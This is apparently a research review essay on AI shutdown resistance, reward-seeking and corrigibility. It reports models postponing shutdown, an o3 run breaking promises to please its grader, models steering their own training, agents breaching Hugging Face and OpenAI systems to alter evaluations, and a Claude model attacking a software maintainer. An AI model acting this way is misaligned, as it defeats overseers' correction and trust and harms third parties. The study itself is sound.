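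A model's overall rate of resistance to stop orders can be misleading. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the orders it couldn't verify but none of those it could. A model determined to finish its work would have resisted the verifiable orders too, so Fable 5 seems to have been guarding against impostors. Gemini stopped for nearly everyone, which makes it easy for its operators to stop but also easy for saboteurs.

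In the developers' conversations, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the order and found it genuine, so suspicion doesn't explain every failure. These cases made up roughly 0.9% of all tests there. Some came from confusion, where a model might agree to stop but choose the action for postponing. Others were related to the model's work. Kimi confirmed that one order was real but postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix and not yet submitted it. When Kimi read in another order that it had nearly used up its budget, it decided to work faster.

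In these main runs, models resisted least when they were told that somebody had cancelled the task. We would expect this if they cared about the assigned task, because cancelling it leaves nothing to finish. A model protecting itself would have no reason to treat this order differently, although the cancellation message also differed in not telling the model to terminate. Reward-seeking is harder to rule out, because a model may have learned in RL that only finished work is rewarded. The reasons models give aren't conclusive either. On the benchmark with the least resistance, models gave no reason for about half the failures.

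Other experiments give some support to the imitation explanation. In University of California research covered by Fortune (2026), models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying how people protect those they care about. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained only to predict text choose misaligned actions more or less often depending on what their training texts say about AI. If imitation also explains resistance to shutdown, changing those texts should change how fully trained models respond to an order to stop.

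### What does the grader want?

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in 2022 that RL doesn't by default produce agents that value reward. Reward strengthens whatever the agent was doing when the reward arrived, so rewarding an agent for putting rubbish away may only build habits of recognising rubbish and picking it up. Christiano's prediction conflicts with this argument. To test the prediction, researchers need to distinguish a model whose goal is to please its grader from one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, but the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

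*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what a model believed. One copy of the model was trained on thousands of invented documents saying, for example, that the grader likes double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leaders like single ones, and a second copy was trained on documents saying the reverse. If each copy uses the quotation marks that its documents say the grader likes, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the leaders'. The documents never described an AI acting on these preferences, so that the model couldn't simply imitate one.

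The researchers applied this to four stages of an RL run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, leaders or a fictional European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general.

They also tested whether a model would break a promise, which is more serious than a choice of punctuation. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%. The researchers usually measure such gaps in log-odds, which still show a change when a rate is near 0% or 100%. In log-odds,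 the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

This is better evidence about goals than the shutdown tests, because the researchers changed one belief and the behaviour changed with it. A model that cared only about the assigned task would have broken its promise at the same rate either way. The experiment doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval in itself or uses it to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the second kind of model needs an extra piece of reasoning, "please the grader only while it helps my real goal", which might fade because training never uses it. This argument is plausible, but it is based on what training should favour rather than on observation.

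The evidence comes from a single RL run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. In a separate check, Højmark and colleagues studied a model that another group had trained until it learned to cheat on tests. On one measure of coding style, that model shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Training that rewards cheating may therefore teach a general habit of pleasing graders as well as particular tricks.

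A reward-seeker can look perfectly corrigible in a shutdown test because it expects the test to reward stopping. It may also misjudge what a test rewards. Researchers at OpenAI note that a model can correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. A reward-seeker is also likely to stop behaving well when nobody is grading it, or when it can take control of the grading.

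### Which habits spread

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology to track traits that spread in training although the reward doesn't target them. George Price published it in 1970. In its simplest form it is:

*change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success*

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and succeeds in 50% of those and 40% of the rest. Average success is 42%, and the covariance between thinking about the grader and succeeding is 0.016, so the share of attempts in which the model thinks about its grader grows by about 4 percentage points, to 24%. If the advantage stays the same, the share reaches about 70% after ten rounds, even though nobody intended to reward thinking about graders.

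Varied training may strengthen this effect. If all 1,000 rounds of training take place in one environment, a trick that works only there gets 1,000 rounds of practice. If the rounds are divided equally among 100 environments, it gets 10. A strategy that works everywhere gets 1,000 in both cases. In a toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

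But doing what the user asked also works across environments, as long as the graders reward it. It earns less reward than reward-seeking only where a grader rewards something else, so the difference depends largely on how often developers' graders are wrong. A model with a long-term goal of its own could also do well in every environment by doing what the graders reward. The mathematics is therefore a reason to think narrow habits are less likely, but it doesn't show which broad strategy replaces them.

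### Models that consider their own training

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo Research, October 2026) reports behavior closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions in training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

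Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, did something similar when it tried to persuade the people whose scores would shape it. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* quotes it telling human evaluators that they would score its refusal to help with hacking as unhelpful, and that training on such scores would make future AIs more willing to do harm.

Neither finding looks much like ordinary pursuit of a task, because a model that is only pursuing a task has no reason to think about its successors. Reward-seeking is also a poor explanation if the model gives up reward now to influence later training. Imitation is quite plausible, because the training texts contain many discussions of AIs that protect their values this way. The motive may matter less than usual for corrigibility, since a model that steers its own training interferes with correction even if its values are good.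 A useful test would be to tell GLM-5.3 that its developers have changed their minds and want the goal removed. If it serves its developers, it should stop protecting the goal, but if the goal has become its own, it should keep protecting it.

### Wrong goals or noise?

A model that pursues a goal of its own should fail in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by splitting models' errors into bias, which is the same each time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

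*error incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)*

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 and 110 equally often is right on average, so its incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 105 and 115 has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 25, so its incoherence is 25/125, or 0.2.

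In every task and leading model measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others. The first result fits poorly with Soares's expectation that systems that handle long tasks would keep returning to a target. It suggests that models often fail at long tasks because they stop working consistently toward a target.

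The measure covers only failures, though, so it leaves out cases where a model steers steadily to the right result. Variance also doesn't prove that a model lacks goals. If a model plays a rebellious character in 5 runs out of 100, the measure will count much of the resulting error as noise, even though the character may pursue its aim very competently in those five runs. That pattern would suggest imitation more than a stable goal, but those runs would still be a problem for whoever was running the model.

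### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that five agents also got into OpenAI's own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

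Reward-seeking is the obvious explanation, and METR's finding about the motive supports it. But an agent that only wanted to do the task might also look for the scoring rules if it was unsure what the task required. Some agents may have joined because others had, as a predictor continues a conversation in its current direction. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one group of agents the full scoring rules and telling another that there would be no score. Agents that only wanted to clarify the task should lose interest once they know the rules, while reward-seekers might still try to change them.

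We can explain the break-in without assuming the agents had any goal beyond the evaluation, which may be somewhat reassuring. But they got past the limits on them and altered settings that people relied on to judge their behavior. Soares's word "obstacle" describes fairly well how they treated those limits.

The other incident took place in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had internet access, and the testers had switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic (October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

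*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. This is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the target was part of a game. It looks more like the model pursued its assigned task and gave too little weight to the harm it knew about, as Byrnes's design would if its weights were set badly. Reward-seeking would look much the same, but researchers could test for it by changing the model's beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

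Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become more honest or only more suspicious. Nobody had ordered Mythos 5 to stop, so the incident isn't direct evidence about shutdown. It still matters to anyone who hopes that a model's scruples will restrain its planning, because the model could state the scruple but didn't act on it.

### How much does ordinary obedience show?

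Those who think the reply has held up can point to how rarely the strongest models disobey a clear order. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, four of the seven models failed to comply at most 1.1% of the time on either benchmark when they could check who was giving the order. They never failed to comply in the developers' conversations, which outside judges found much harder to recognise as tests. Soares had said that success at long tasks without more wanting would be a contradiction or an extreme surprise. Models now handle day-long software tasks, and they usually stop when told to. Much of the remaining resistance depends on how people word the order, as Christiano's objection would lead us to expect of a system that gets its aims from its instructions. Thorstad thinks that most of Palisade's results for the models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

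The other side answers that the claim hasn't really been tested yet. Soares was describing a matter of degree, and a day of programming is much shorter than the engineering projects he had in mind. An AI that can't get away with resisting has a reason to give in whatever it wants, so an assistant's daily acceptance of correction is weak evidence about its motives. The experiment with the promise shows how this could work, since the same version of o3 looked honest or dishonest depending on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more RL and models understand their situation better.

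Both sides could learn more from tests that kept the wording of the order fixed while increasing the models' capability, the length of the tasks and the apparent chance that evasion would work. If resistance rose steadily even though the order was clear, Soares would look right. If it stayed near zero in models that believed nobody was watching, the reply would be much stronger. So far the evidence on capability is mixed. In 2025, the three most capable models in Palisade's tests resisted the most, while in 2026 the model that resisted most with the check available was Qwen 3.8 27B, which is fairly small. But the experiments were very different, and developers had a year between them to train their models to stop.
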